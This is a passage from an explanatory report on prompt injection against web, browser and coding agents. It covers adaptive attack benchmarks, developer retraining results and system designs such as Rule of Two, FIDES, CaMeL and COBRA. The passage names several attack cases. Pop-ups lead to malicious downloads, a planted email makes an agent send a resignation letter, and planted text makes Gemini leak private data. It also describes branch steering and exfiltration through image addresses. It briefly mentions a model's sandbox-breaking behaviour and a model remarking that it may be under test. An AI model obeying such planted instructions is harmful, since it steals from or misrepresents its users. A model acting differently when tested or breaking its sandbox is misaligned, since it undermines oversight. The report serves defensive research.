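In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, a year after *The Attacker Moves Second*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested defences for agents that click and type on websites. They made 360 pages based on ten real sites, each with a pop-up that looks routine, such as a request to sign in or prove that the visitor is human. The pop-up's button leads to a malicious download, a fake login form or a page that asks for permissions, but a screenshot doesn't show this.

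Half the pages were for agents that see only screenshots, and half for browser agents, which also receive a list of the page's buttons and links. In the adaptive version, a language model had information about how the defence worked but no access to its internal parameters. It could change the pop-up's wording and some of the page's appearance, with at most ten tries per page. An attack counted as successful if the agent requested the file, typed something into the fake form or granted the permission before the defence intervened.

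The adaptive attacks succeeded about 92 percent of the time against both kinds of agent, averaged over 11 defences for browser agents and 10 for the others. Adaptation accounts for only part of this success, because the new pages already succeeded about 81 percent of the time against browser agents and 78 percent against the others before any adaptation. The table shows some results for browser agents.

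| Defence | Older benchmark | New pages, fixed | New pages, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 89% | – |
| WARD-2B, which examines the page | 0% | 87% | 92% |
| SnapGuard, which examines the screenshot | 0% | 16% | 81% |
| DeAction, which checks each action against the user's task | 0% | 70% | 74% |
| A warning in the agent's instructions | 38% | 94% | 97% |

WARD-2B stopped all the older pop-ups, which stated the malicious request openly. It failed on the new ones before anyone had tailored them to defeat it, so a second fixed test from a different source would have exposed the problem. *PIArena* (2026) likewise found that defences that work on one benchmark often fail on others.

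SnapGuard passed both fixed tests and failed only when the attacker adapted. Nearly all its alarms on the new pages came from a check on how complex the screenshot looked, which the plain borders of many pages happened to trigger. SnapGuard was responding to the layout, which an attacker can change, rather than to the deception.

Zhang and colleagues then retrained WARD-2B on their attack pages. Its failure rate on the fixed set of pages fell to zero, but it raised false alarms on 77 percent of harmless pop-ups for browser agents and 39 percent for screenshot agents, up from about 1 percent. A new search against the retrained detector might also find pages it misses.

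The attacker and the main agent both used Qwen3-VL-8B, a fairly small model. About nine in ten of the fixed pages fooled the agent when it had no defence, so the benchmark mainly shows whether a defence can protect an easily fooled agent. A stronger agent might ignore more of the pop-ups by itself. The attacks also worked well on two other open models, but Zhang and colleagues didn't try them on the largest commercial ones.

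### Is such a strong attacker realistic?

A company might reasonably object that no thief will have a research team, a large computing budget and a view of the agent's reasoning. *AutoDojo* makes a similar objection and treats the results of Nasr and colleagues as evidence of what can be broken in principle. Some of the attackers in that work saw a filter's confidence scores, for example, but a real thief may only learn whether the money arrived.

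Nasr and colleagues answer that security can legitimately depend on how much computing power an attack needs, as it does in cryptography, where breaking a good cipher would take more than anyone has. A defence that a cluster of commodity processors can break in 24 hours doesn't meet that standard. Their own search often needed much less computation. When it succeeded, it took a median of 13 to 110 queries, depending on the model and the defence.

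*AutoDojo* tested a more limited attacker, who didn't know which defence was in use, saw only how many times each attack text succeeded and had six rounds to improve it. Against GPT-4o-mini with the PIGuard filter, this attacker succeeded 28 percent of the time, compared with zero for the fixed attack. On four other models with the same filter, the success rate was only 1 to 11 percent. Even this limited attacker showed that the fixed test was misleading, but most of the attacks still failed.

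Hofer and colleagues also kept the budget modest. Their best search succeeded about 45 percent of the time against a small open model and less than 5 percent of the time against GPT-5. But they ran each search four times, and at least one run succeeded against GPT-5 in 30 percent of the 80 combinations of user task and attack. A run took 2.4 hours on average. Injections that a gradient search found on the small model almost never worked on GPT-5, so practising on an open model can't always replace access to the real target.

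The objection is strongest where the defender can see each attempt and the attacker loses something by making it. A bank that blocks suspicious senders, for example, won't let anyone make 800 queries. The objection is much weaker where attackers can practise on their own copy of the system, because the chance to attack thousands of users may justify the effort of one private search.

With the same budget, attackers also succeed more often when they use better models. When Hofer and colleagues replaced GPT-5 with the smaller GPT-5-mini as the attacking model, the success rate of the same search against GPT-5 fell from 4.7 to 0.4 percent. A defence that looks safe against today's cheap models may therefore fail as cheap models improve.

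### What a robustness claim should include

No experiment of this kind can prove that a defence is secure. As Nasr and colleagues point out, it can only show that a tester tried to break the defence and failed, so readers need to know how hard the tester tried.

*PISmith* (2026) shows how much a test result can depend on the kind of attack used. Against a version of MetaSecAlign, three search methods averaged success rates of 11 to 21 percent on the first try, which might have seemed a good result for the defence in an adaptive test. An attacking model trained by reinforcement learning then averaged 87 percent on the first try and 100 percent within ten tries. A robustness claim should therefore list every kind of attack used and state whether skilled people also tried to break the defence.

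The same trained attacker failed against most of the systems in *RAISED* (2026), which presents a new defence against prompt injection. Its score against them stayed at zero throughout training, so it had nothing to learn from. *RAISED* notes that "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness" and limits its claims to fixed attacks.

A claim that a defence works should quantify the attacker's effort. *AdversariaLLM* (2025) records the number of queries, the time taken and the amount of computation, because an attack can be low on one measure and high on another. The claim should also give the date and name the attacking model. Success rates for several attack budgets are more useful than a single figure, since an operator can compare the cost of each attack with the value of what a thief could steal.

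The choice of cases can also change the result. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that fixed attacks rarely succeeded against some defences, but adaptive attacks on the same defences succeeded up to 50 percent of the time. However, the fixed attacks were tested on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on only 40, taken from a vulnerable subset, so the selection may explain part of the gap. In *AutoDojo*, adapted attacks on GPT-4o-mini with PIGuard succeeded 17 percent of the time when the user spelled out the whole task and 54 percent when the user told the agent to follow the instructions in a document, although the second figure comes from only 24 cases.

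For the bill-paying assistant, a developer might publish a claim like this one, with invented numbers:

- **Threat model:** the attacker can email the user and knows the assistant's design, but doesn't have the user's password. The attacker wins if a payment goes to an account the user didn't intend.
- **Test:** in November 2026, testers used evolutionary search, reinforcement learning and five paid specialists on 200 payment tasks, with up to 500 attempts per task. The claim names the assistant's model and the attacking model.
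- **Result:** at least one attempt succeeded on 4 tasks with the defence and on 60 without it. All 4 successes came after the hundredth attempt.
- **Cost:** the assistant completed 81 percent of ordinary tasks with the defence and 85 percent without it, and it wrongly blocked 2 percent of genuine bills.
- **Access:** outsiders can download the defence and try to break it.

A mail provider that blocks a sender after 20 suspicious messages may protect its customers less than they expect, because an attacker can buy the same assistant and make the first hundred attempts privately.

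## Can developers train models faster than attackers adapt?

A test result describes one version of a model, and developers release new versions every few months. They can train each version on the attacks that beat the previous one, and attackers can then look for attacks that beat the new one. Game theorists call this a repeated game, because the same players play many times and can learn from earlier rounds.

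Each round resembles the spam games, with the developer moving first. The spammers in Dalvi and colleagues' game could go back to an old trick, but a developer can make that harder by keeping old attacks in the training data. Timing also matters more, because an attack earns money only until somebody notices it and fixes the weakness. A developer can therefore gain by making successful attacks rarer or by ending them sooner.

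### OpenAI's automated attacker

ChatGPT Atlas is a web browser in which ChatGPT can read pages, click and type for the user. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) explains how the company used reinforcement learning to train a language model to find prompt injections that work on Atlas.

The attacking model can test drafts of an attack in a simulator before it settles on a final version. The simulator runs the browser agent on each draft and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacking model can then revise the draft and test it again, several times if needed. Some of the attacks take dozens or even hundreds of steps, and without the record the attacking model couldn't tell whether an attack had failed at the first step or the last.

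In one attack that the model found, an email in the user's inbox contained instructions to resign. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead.

OpenAI then trains new versions of the agent against its best attacking model, focusing on the attacks that still succeed. The records also show gaps in other safeguards, such as monitoring and the agent's standing instructions. If criminals start using a new method, OpenAI can imitate it and put it through the same process. By the December 2025 announcement, all Atlas users had a model retrained in this way.

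A developer has advantages over outsiders. OpenAI can examine the model's internal parameters, knows how its own defences work and has a lot of computing power. Its attacking model also has access to the agent's full reasoning, which OpenAI doesn't show to the public. OpenAI expects the attacking model to improve as its language models do, but Hofer and colleagues found that outsiders benefit from better models too.

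According to OpenAI, the attacking model found strategies that its human testers hadn't found and that didn't appear in outside reports. The company didn't say how many attacks found by humans the model had missed, or publish success rates from before and after the retraining. An attacker and an agent from the same laboratory may also share blind spots, as copies of KataGo did in self-play.

### Gemini before and after training

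Google DeepMind has published figures for a similar process. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an attacker could make Gemini send a user's private data, such as a passport number, to a stranger. The attacker plants text in an email or calendar event without knowing the data or the user's earlier conversation.

Write *x* for the planted text, *u* for what the user has asked, *d* for the private data, and *S* for a score that is 1 if Gemini sends *d* to the attacker and 0 if it doesn't. The attacker looks for

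max E[ *S*(*x*, *u*, *d*) ],

where the maximum runs over all possible texts and the mean over users. In the worst-case loss that Carlini and colleagues defined, the maximum is inside the mean, because the attacker can tailor the input to each case. Here a single text has to work on as many users as possible. This is harder for the attacker, but a text that works can go to thousands of people at almost no extra cost.

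The researchers used three kinds of automated search. In Actor-Critic, one language model writes texts and another suggests improvements, based on the estimated probability that Gemini will do what the attacker wants. Beam Search adds random fragments to a text and keeps those that raise this probability. TAP uses only Gemini's responses and favours texts that bring them closer to the desired action. Against Gemini 2.0 without defences, at least one of the three succeeded more than 70 percent of the time in every setting tested. Finding a highly successful text cost less than $10.

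For Gemini 2.5, the researchers generated thousands of successful attacks and paired them with responses in which the model did what the user had asked and ignored the planted text. They got these responses by adding a warning to the model's input and keeping the answers in which it resisted. They trained the model on the pairs and also used reinforcement learning. The training covered the email tool but not the calendar tool, so the calendar results show how far the resistance carried over to a new tool.

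The table gives the success rate of the best text that each search found, tested on conversations that the search had not used.

| Search | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The average attack success rate across the six comparisons fell from 89 to 42 percent. Training stopped nearly all the attacks that contained random fragments, but it did much less against TAP, which writes ordinary language. Shi and colleagues think Gemini 2.5's greater ability probably offset some of the training's benefit. They found that models better at following instructions are sometimes easier to attack, presumably because they also follow an attacker's instructions better.

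The training didn't increase the number of queries TAP needed, either. TAP found its best text after 2,160 queries in both tasks, compared with 2,700 and 4,320 against Gemini 2.0.

Before searching for new attacks on Gemini 2.5, the researchers tested it on 1,799 prompts containing attacks designed for Gemini 2.0. The success rate dropped from 92 to 18 percent. They acknowledge that without the new searches, they would have overestimated the model's robustness.

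It helped a great deal to add a second defence, a warning after the untrusted material that told the model not to reveal private information. With the warning, TAP succeeded in the calendar task 10.8 percent of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 6.2 percent against Gemini 2.5. Most of that protection evidently came from the warning rather than the training. But a blanket warning would interfere when users want an agent to share private data, for example to send a passport number to a travel agent. Shi and colleagues also suspect that the warning may work less well against attacks that need several actions in a row.

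Developers have often worried that this kind of training makes a model worse at ordinary work. Shi and colleagues found no noticeable loss, and Gemini 2.5 scored about as well as other leading models on a public leaderboard when it came out.

### Five results for one model

Success rates on published tests have fallen a long way since then, at least for some developers. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, a safety document, reports that attacks succeeded 0.2 percent of the time with one attempt and 2.0 percent with 15, on a benchmark run by the security company Gray Swan. The rates for the previous model, Claude Opus 4.8, were 0.5 and 5.5 percent.

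The benchmark consisted of 1,130 attacks from a public competition, chosen because they worked on several models. Entrants had adapted them to the models in the competition, not to Opus 5. Six weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gave results for Opus 5 on a larger version of the benchmark and in other tests, including two with automated attackers.

| Test of Claude Opus 5 | Successful attempts without injection safeguards | With safeguards | Scenarios broken with safeguards |
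|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan's benchmark, July | 0.2% | – | – |
| Larger version, September | 0.4% | – | – |
| Browser tasks, July | 3.7% | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Coding, earlier attacker, September | 2.7% | 0.4% | 11 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker, September | 90.9% | 18.2% | 40 of 40 |

In the coding tests, an attacking system called Shade, also from Gray Swan, had 200 attempts at each scenario. The stronger version had trained for longer and on more varied attacks. Anthropic considers it much more powerful than a realistic attacker because it had practised on the same 40 scenarios used in the test, and real attackers seldom know the exact task in advance. Even so, a model's resistance varied strikingly between tests, from almost every attack to almost none.

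Some of the failures attributed to Opus 5 in September came from the older Opus 4.8, because Anthropic's filters redirect some requests that look like hacking to that model. With the earlier Shade attacker, Opus 4.8 produced more than half of the answers attributed to Opus 5. With the stronger attacker, though, some attacks succeeded against Opus 5 itself.

Fable 5.1 had the best results on the benchmark, with an attack success rate of 0.1 percent for one attempt and 1.0 percent for 15 attempts. The stronger Shade attacker succeeded against it 56.9 percent of the time without safeguards, but every success came through Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself without a failure. It may be very robust, but these requests may also have been easier to resist, because the filter had already removed the ones that looked most like hacking.

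Its successor, Fable 5.2, still hands blocked hacking requests to Opus 4.8. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Fable 5.2 blocked about 60 percent fewer such requests in early testing, so Opus 4.8 should have fewer chances to fail. Fable 5.2 also remarked more often than other recent Claude models that it might be in a test, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

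More capable models aren't reliably more robust. In the July browser test, attacks on Claude Mythos 5 succeeded 29.7 percent of the time without safeguards, compared with 0.9 percent for the less capable Claude Sonnet 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in late September, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt injection test. But Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests from its own users less often than the other models Anthropic compared.

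Agents that work through screens designed for people remain the most vulnerable. On the larger benchmark, attackers given 15 attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded 4.1 percent of the time in such tasks, compared with 0.3 percent in coding. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that Anthropic's cheaper Haiku 5.5 has the same weakness, although it did about as well as larger models against adaptive attackers.

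Other developers' models did worse on Gray Swan's benchmark. In September the best of them, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, had an attack success rate of 9.2 percent after 15 attempts, and most had rates between 24 and 53 percent.

### Fifteen attempts and a thousand

If every attempt succeeds with probability *p*, regardless of what happened before, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

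1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

At 0.2 percent per attempt, 15 attempts give about 3 percent and 1,000 give about 86 percent.

However, attempts on Opus 5, like those on GPT 5.6 Sol, are not independent, and the measured success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0 percent, below the 3 percent expected if they were. The gap between expected and measured rates is much larger in older results that cover more attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, attackers succeeded 4.7 percent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 percent with ten and 63 percent with 100.

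| Attempts | Measured for Opus 4.5 | If attempts were independent | If 37% of cases never fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% | 34% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% | 63% |

The last column is based on the assumption that no attempt ever works in 37 percent of cases, and that each attempt has a 7.5 percent chance of working in the rest. This fits the measured figures well, though other assumptions might fit equally well. If the assumptions used here are roughly right, an attacker who has failed 100 times should try another target rather than make 900 more attempts.

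Anthropic's July tests on computer tasks show the same thing more directly. Shade made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios, and about 15 of the 2,800 attempts succeeded against Opus 5. All of the successes were in one scenario, whereas successes spread at random would have affected about nine. The average success rate of 0.5 percent therefore greatly understates the risk for a user whose work resembles that scenario and overstates it for the other scenarios tested.

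When the chance of success differs between cases but stays fixed within each one, the average success rate after many attempts can't exceed what the formula gives. So for Opus 5, the expected success rate after 1,000 attempts of the same quality would be at most 86 percent.

An attacker who learns from failures can succeed more often. According to VentureBeat, when the security company Promptfoo tried to get GPT-5.2 to break its rules, its success rate rose from 4.3 percent at the start to 78.5 percent in conversations with several turns. Those were jailbreaks, in which the attacker talks to the model directly. An attacker who plants text on a web page usually gets less feedback.

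### What a successful attack costs

A thief cares less about the success rate than about the cost of each success. Suppose an attack text costs $10 to find, as it did for Gemini 2.0, and sending it to 10,000 people's assistants costs another $10. If it works on 70 percent of them, each success costs about 0.3 cents. If the developer's training cuts the rate to 0.2 percent, the thief gets 20 successes at $1 each. That is 350 times the earlier cost, but a thief who steals $100 each time still makes a profit of $1,980.

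The developer can make the attack unprofitable by making it harder to find. If the search costs $3,000 instead of $10, the attacker loses about $1,000. The developer can also spot and block the attack quickly. If it does so after 500 messages, the attacker can expect one success and loses money if the search cost more than about $100. OpenAI's process is meant to do both by finding attacks before criminals do and shortening the time between an attack and a fix.

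Training models faster helps only if somebody notices the attack. A criminal who takes a small sum from each of many users, like the $3 licence fee, could go unnoticed and keep using the same text for months.

The example also assumes the attacker's text is no better than average. The 0.2 percent for Opus 5 is an average over many attacks, and an attacker who could practise would send only the one that worked best. But Anthropic points out that attackers usually don't know how a particular target has set up its agent, and that repeated attempts make them easier to detect.

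An operator therefore can't judge from success rates alone whether an attack would be profitable. Anthropic's coding results would help more if they included the cost of training the stronger Shade attacker. If it cost millions of dollars, few thieves would build one to steal from individual users, though a government might build one to spy on them.

### Has anyone solved prompt injection?

In the browser test, Opus 5 had no failures in 129 scenarios when Anthropic switched on auto mode, which combines two safeguards. One looks for injected instructions in the material the model reads, and the other blocks actions that look dangerous. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* treated the result as a possible breakthrough but noted that it depended on auto mode. Seven months earlier, OpenAI had compared prompt injection to online scams and called it "unlikely to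 ever be fully 'solved'".

Zero failures in 129 scenarios is a good but limited result. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, the true failure rate could be as high as 2.3 percent at the 95 percent confidence level. In the September version of the test, auto mode again stopped every attack aimed at Opus 5, this time in 110 scenarios. But those attacks came from tests on an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so they show little about how well auto mode would stop an attacker who adapts to it.

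The programmer Simon Willison describes an attack by Johann Rehberger, a well-known prompt injection specialist, that tricks the coding agent Claude Code into running malicious code from a downloaded file. Rehberger claims that it works 80 percent of the time with auto mode on. In a few runs, Claude detected the malicious program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the command. The result doesn't contradict Anthropic's figure of zero, which was for a browser agent, but it suggests that the same safeguards can fail badly elsewhere.

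Commercial interests may affect the numbers too. Anthropic benefits from low attack success rates because it sells the models and safeguards it tests, while Gray Swan sells security testing and benefits from a continuing supply of new attacks. However, Anthropic published the 90.9 percent result for its own model and plans to use the stronger attacker as its main coding test.

OpenAI's view fits the evidence better than the idea that the problem is close to solved. In tests, the same attacks have succeeded less often against successive models, which probably matters a good deal in practice because most criminals reuse methods that already work. But when Gray Swan trained a better attacker, that attacker succeeded in all 40 coding scenarios against a model that had looked nearly safe in July. Developers seem to be ahead of attackers who copy known tricks, but there is little evidence that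 they are ahead of attackers with the time and money to train their own model.

OpenAI also gives its users advice that applies whether developers or attackers are ahead. It recommends keeping the agent logged out of websites when a task doesn't require an account, giving it narrow instructions and reading its confirmation requests carefully. An agent that isn't logged in to the user's bank can't transfer money from the user's account to an attacker, even if it obeys an injection.

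## Can a system be built so that a deceived model does little harm?

Keeping an agent logged out of the user's bank is a simple use of least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the permissions its current task requires. Security engineers rely on it because they expect some part of every system to fail eventually. With AI agents, they assume that somebody will sooner or later deceive the model, so they limit what a deceived model can do.

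For example, the user of the bill-paying assistant could give it access only to a separate account holding $1,200, enough for a month's bills. An attacker who takes complete control of the assistant can then steal at most $1,200, whereas training the model to resist attacks does not cap the loss.

Agents do many different tasks, so a fixed set of permissions will be too wide for some. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, discusses granting each permission only when a task needs it and withdrawing it straight afterwards. This is awkward for recurring tasks, such as updating a calendar every day from the user's inbox.

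An attacker can also abuse the permissions that a task needs. An article in SC Media points out that isolating an agent from the rest of a computer doesn't stop it from leaking secrets if its job requires both the secrets and internet access. Similarly, the bill-paying assistant has to be able to send payments, and an attacker can try to change the recipient.

### Three risky abilities in one agent

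Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against giving one agent all three of the following: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world. An attacker can plant instructions in the content that get such an agent to collect the data and send it out. Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft. Ways to send data out are easy to overlook, because even loading an image from an attacker's website can carry stolen data in the image's address.

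Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers more kinds of harm. Within one session, an agent may have at most two of these properties:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three must have supervision, such as a person who approves its actions. Meta intends the rule to apply until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection.

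The table applies both rules to the bill-paying assistant, with different permissions for each task.

| Task | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise new email on the screen | Allowed | Allowed |
| Pay the rent when the user asks, without reading email | Allowed | Allowed |
| Compare electricity suppliers online, without access to the mailbox or bank | Allowed | Allowed |
| Read new email and delete the junk | Allowed | Needs supervision |
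| Read emailed bills and move savings into the current account to cover them | Allowed | Needs supervision |
| Read emailed bills and pay them | Forbidden | Needs supervision |
| Answer strangers' email using information from the mailbox | Forbidden | Needs supervision |

The rules differ on deleting junk and moving savings. Neither task sends anything to an outsider, so the trifecta is incomplete, but a malicious email could still make the assistant delete a genuine bill. Paying a bill completes the trifecta because the payment goes to an outsider with a description that could contain private data.

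The user could satisfy the Rule of Two by letting the assistant read email only from known suppliers, but this wouldn't stop an attacker who had taken over a supplier's mailbox. It would be safer to let the assistant read everything but pay only accounts the user has already approved. Meta acknowledges that an agent can follow the rule and still fail, and the rule isn't meant to prevent lesser harms such as false information in a summary.

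Both rules also treat an email to the user's accountant about an invoice much like an email to a stranger about the user's health. To tell these emails apart, a system has to track individual pieces of data.

### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control means tracking which data came from whom and where it may go. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system developed at Microsoft that gives each piece of data two labels. The integrity label marks the data as trusted or untrusted, and the confidentiality label can list the people who may read it.

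Anything derived from the data inherits its labels. If one source of a summary is untrusted, so is the summary. If *R*(*x*) is the set of people who may read *x*, and *R*(*y*) the set who may read *y*, then a text based on both has the readers

*R*(*x*) ∩ *R*(*y*),

the people who are in both sets. Before each action, software outside the model checks the labels against a policy. One policy allows an important action, such as a payment, only if the decision to take it was based entirely on trusted data. Another allows the agent to send information only to people who may read it.

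Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example without an attacker. Alex asks an assistant to answer some email. Priya has sent Alex the quarterly sales figures, and Marco, who isn't supposed to see the figures yet, has also written. Once the assistant has read both emails, it can't reply to Marco without asking, because only Alex is allowed to read both. If Priya had copied Marco in, the assistant could send the reply automatically.

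Rewording an email doesn't help an attacker, because the check depends on where the text came from, not what it says. But nobody can reliably tell which parts of a model's input influenced its output, so the system has to assume that all of them did. After an ordinary agent reads one stranger's email, the system treats everything it does next as untrusted, and the policy on payments stops it from paying even the user's rent.

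### A planner that never reads the email

One way to limit the harm a deceived model can do is to divide the work between two models. In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed a privileged model that can use tools but never sees untrusted text, and a quarantined model that reads untrusted text but has no tools. Ordinary software stores the quarantined model's output under a label such as "summary 1". The privileged model can then tell the software to show the user "summary 1" without reading the summary itself.

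Willison called this solution "pretty bad" because it makes assistants harder to build and less convenient to use. Researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich later found a security gap in it, and in 2025 they presented CaMeL, a system meant to close that gap.

Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, describes their example. A user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting. The meeting notes contain the document's name and Bob's address. CaMeL handles the request in five steps:

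1. The privileged model reads the request and nothing else. It writes a short program in a restricted version of Python, which finds the notes, extracts the name and address, fetches the document and sends it.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program one step at a time. It fetches the notes and labels them with their source and permitted readers.
3. The quarantined model reads the notes and returns the document's name and Bob's address. The interpreter can insist that the address has the form of an email address. Both answers inherit the notes' labels.
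4. The interpreter fetches the document, which has its own labels.
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks the labels against the policy. If the policy doesn't already trust the address, the interpreter can ask the user.

Suppose an attacker edits the notes and adds an instruction to forward the user's whole mailbox. The quarantined model may follow it, but that model has no tools, and the program has no step that forwards a mailbox. The attacker could instead replace Bob's address with their own. A system with only the two models would then send the document to the attacker, which is the gap the researchers found. In CaMeL, the false address still carries the notes' label, so the policy check can catch it.

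The attacker could also replace the document's name with another document's name. If the policy allows Bob to read both, he receives the wrong one. The policy limits who gets the user's data, but it doesn't ensure that the system does the task correctly.

### Tasks lost to the policy

These designs deliberately limit what an agent can do. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes researchers who say their designs prevent agents "from solving arbitrary tasks".

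*Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) reports that CaMeL completed 67 percent of the tasks in AgentDojo. Tallam and Miller think many of the failures came from treating all untrusted data as equally risky. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) isolate the effect of the policy by running CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each, with the policy checks on and off. They also ran the tasks with attacks, though not all of these runs finished.

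| | Policy checks off | Policy checks on |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed without an attack, GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 | 18 of 48 |
| Tasks completed without an attack, MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 | 18 of 48 |
| Successful attacks, GPT-5.2 | 1 of 240 | 0 of 231 |
| Successful attacks, MiMo-v2.5 | 4 of 382 | 0 of 357 |

The policy checks reduced the number of completed tasks by nearly half and stopped very few attacks, because few attacks succeeded even without the checks. Garby and colleagues explain this low success rate partly by showing that in 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needs an action that would never appear in the plan. For example, an attacker who wants a transfer fails if the user only asked for a summary of recent payments.

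The policy may still be useful, because AgentDojo's attacks are fixed, whereas an adaptive attacker would concentrate on the remaining 47 combinations, where the plan already contains the action the attacker wants. The exact size of the loss is uncertain because there were only 16 tasks, but Garby and colleagues cite a similar result from a system called TypeGuard, which completed 15 of 21 workplace chat tasks without its policies and 8 with them.

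Randori, an agent built by Garby and colleagues, completed 36 of 48 banking runs with GPT-5.2 while Randori's policy was always on. Before the agent reads any outside data, its planner can mark a particular item as trusted, such as a file the user has mentioned. Without this option, completed runs fell from 36 to 30 with one model and from 31 to 26 with another. Much of CaMeL's loss may therefore come from its particular policy rather than from separating the two models.

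Running two models also takes more time and money. Tallam and Miller estimate that the second model roughly doubles the number of calls, and that checking ten emails could take more than ten seconds. They based the time estimate on GPT-4's speed, so it may be shorter with newer models. The quarantined model can be smaller and cheaper than the planner. Willison notes that it could even run on the user's own computer, which would keep the user's email from the planner's provider.

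### Gaps in the guarantee

CaMeL's protection depends on the interpreter tracking every label correctly, and Garby and colleagues found cases where it didn't. Putting an untrusted value into a longer piece of text could make the result count as trusted. Secrets could also leak, because CaMeL updates a variable's label only when a program changes the variable, and leaving a variable unchanged can reveal a secret too. Suppose a public variable starts as "yes", and the program changes it to "no" unless the user's balance is above $10,000. If the balance is higher, the variable keeps both its value and its public label, and anyone who sees it can infer that the balance is above $10,000.

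An attacker can't write the plan, so they could probably exploit such a fault only if the planner happened to produce the right kind of code. Garby and colleagues avoid these faults with a computer-checked proof that their own interpreter tracks labels correctly.

Secrets can also leak through behaviour that labels don't cover. Tallam and Miller describe a program that leaks a secret number by contacting a website that many times, so that the site's owner can count the visits. CaMeL also trusts whatever the user enters, including text that someone has tricked the user into pasting.

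### Plans that depend on what the agent reads

A planner that sees only the user's request can't prepare for everything. Costa and colleagues define the difficult cases precisely. If *T*(*d*) is the set of action sequences that complete a task when the data turn out to be *d*, the task is data independent if

⋂ *T*(*d*) ≠ ∅,

where the intersection runs over all the data the agent might find. In other words, at least one sequence works whatever the data are. Forwarding the three latest emails is data independent. "Complete the tasks due today in my to-do app" is not, because the right actions depend on the list.

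FIDES can do some of these tasks by letting the planner see only very limited answers. The planner might ask the quarantined model whether a bill is due this week and accept only yes or no. A malicious bill can then affect when the assistant pays, but one yes or no can't contain an account number. With policies enforced, FIDES stopped every attack in the AgentDojo benchmark. It also completed 8 percent more tasks than a basic planner when both used GPT-4o, and 16 percent more with the reasoning model o1.

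This doesn't help if the to-do list says "do what the plumber's email asks". A yes-or-no answer carries too little information to carry out that instruction, and a longer answer gives the plumber, or someone posing as the plumber, control over what the assistant does.

Agents that work through screens have the same difficulty at almost every step, because they don't know what a page will show until it loads. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planner wrote out alternatives in advance, such as what to do if a cookie notice appears. The plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with about 4 for AgentDojo tasks, and roughly half of each plan went unused in a given run. On OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, the protected agents kept at most 57 percent of the performance of leading models.

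### False data and an intact plan

Attackers can also exploit branches written into a plan in advance. For example, a plan that closes cookie notices can lead the agent to click on an advertisement that looks like one. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. It works without adding instructions or making the agent depart from its plan.

Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, tested such attacks and others that changed details like the value in a form. The attacks succeeded 94.4 percent of the time against an ordinary agent and 89.5 percent against one with two models and a fixed plan. Separating the models by itself therefore did very little against false data.

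COBRA gives each branch of the plan its own limits before the agent sees any outside data. The branch for cookie notices might allow the agent to contact only the current site. Other software checks the requests that leave the computer, because a click can do anything from closing a notice to confirming a payment. If the task needs an important detail that no trusted source can supply, such as an account number, COBRA asks the user for it while it is still planning.

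COBRA stopped all 199 attacks in its researchers' test and completed 97 percent as many ordinary tasks as the two-model agent without these limits. That figure doesn't include any loss from the two-model design itself. The researchers designed the attacks to test particular parts of COBRA, and their attacker knew how it worked but couldn't see the plan or adapt to it. Four benchmarks by other researchers contain 1,312 attacks. COBRA's threat model covers 1,259 of them, and COBRA stopped all of those.

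Labels don't solve the problem when the user has asked the agent to follow untrusted data. Only two of 1,296 attacks on Randori succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Garby and colleagues could block the attack only by banning payments based on the file, which meant giving up the task. A user who tells the bill-paying assistant to pay whatever an invoice says has the same problem, and needs to confirm the account number another way, such as by calling the supplier.

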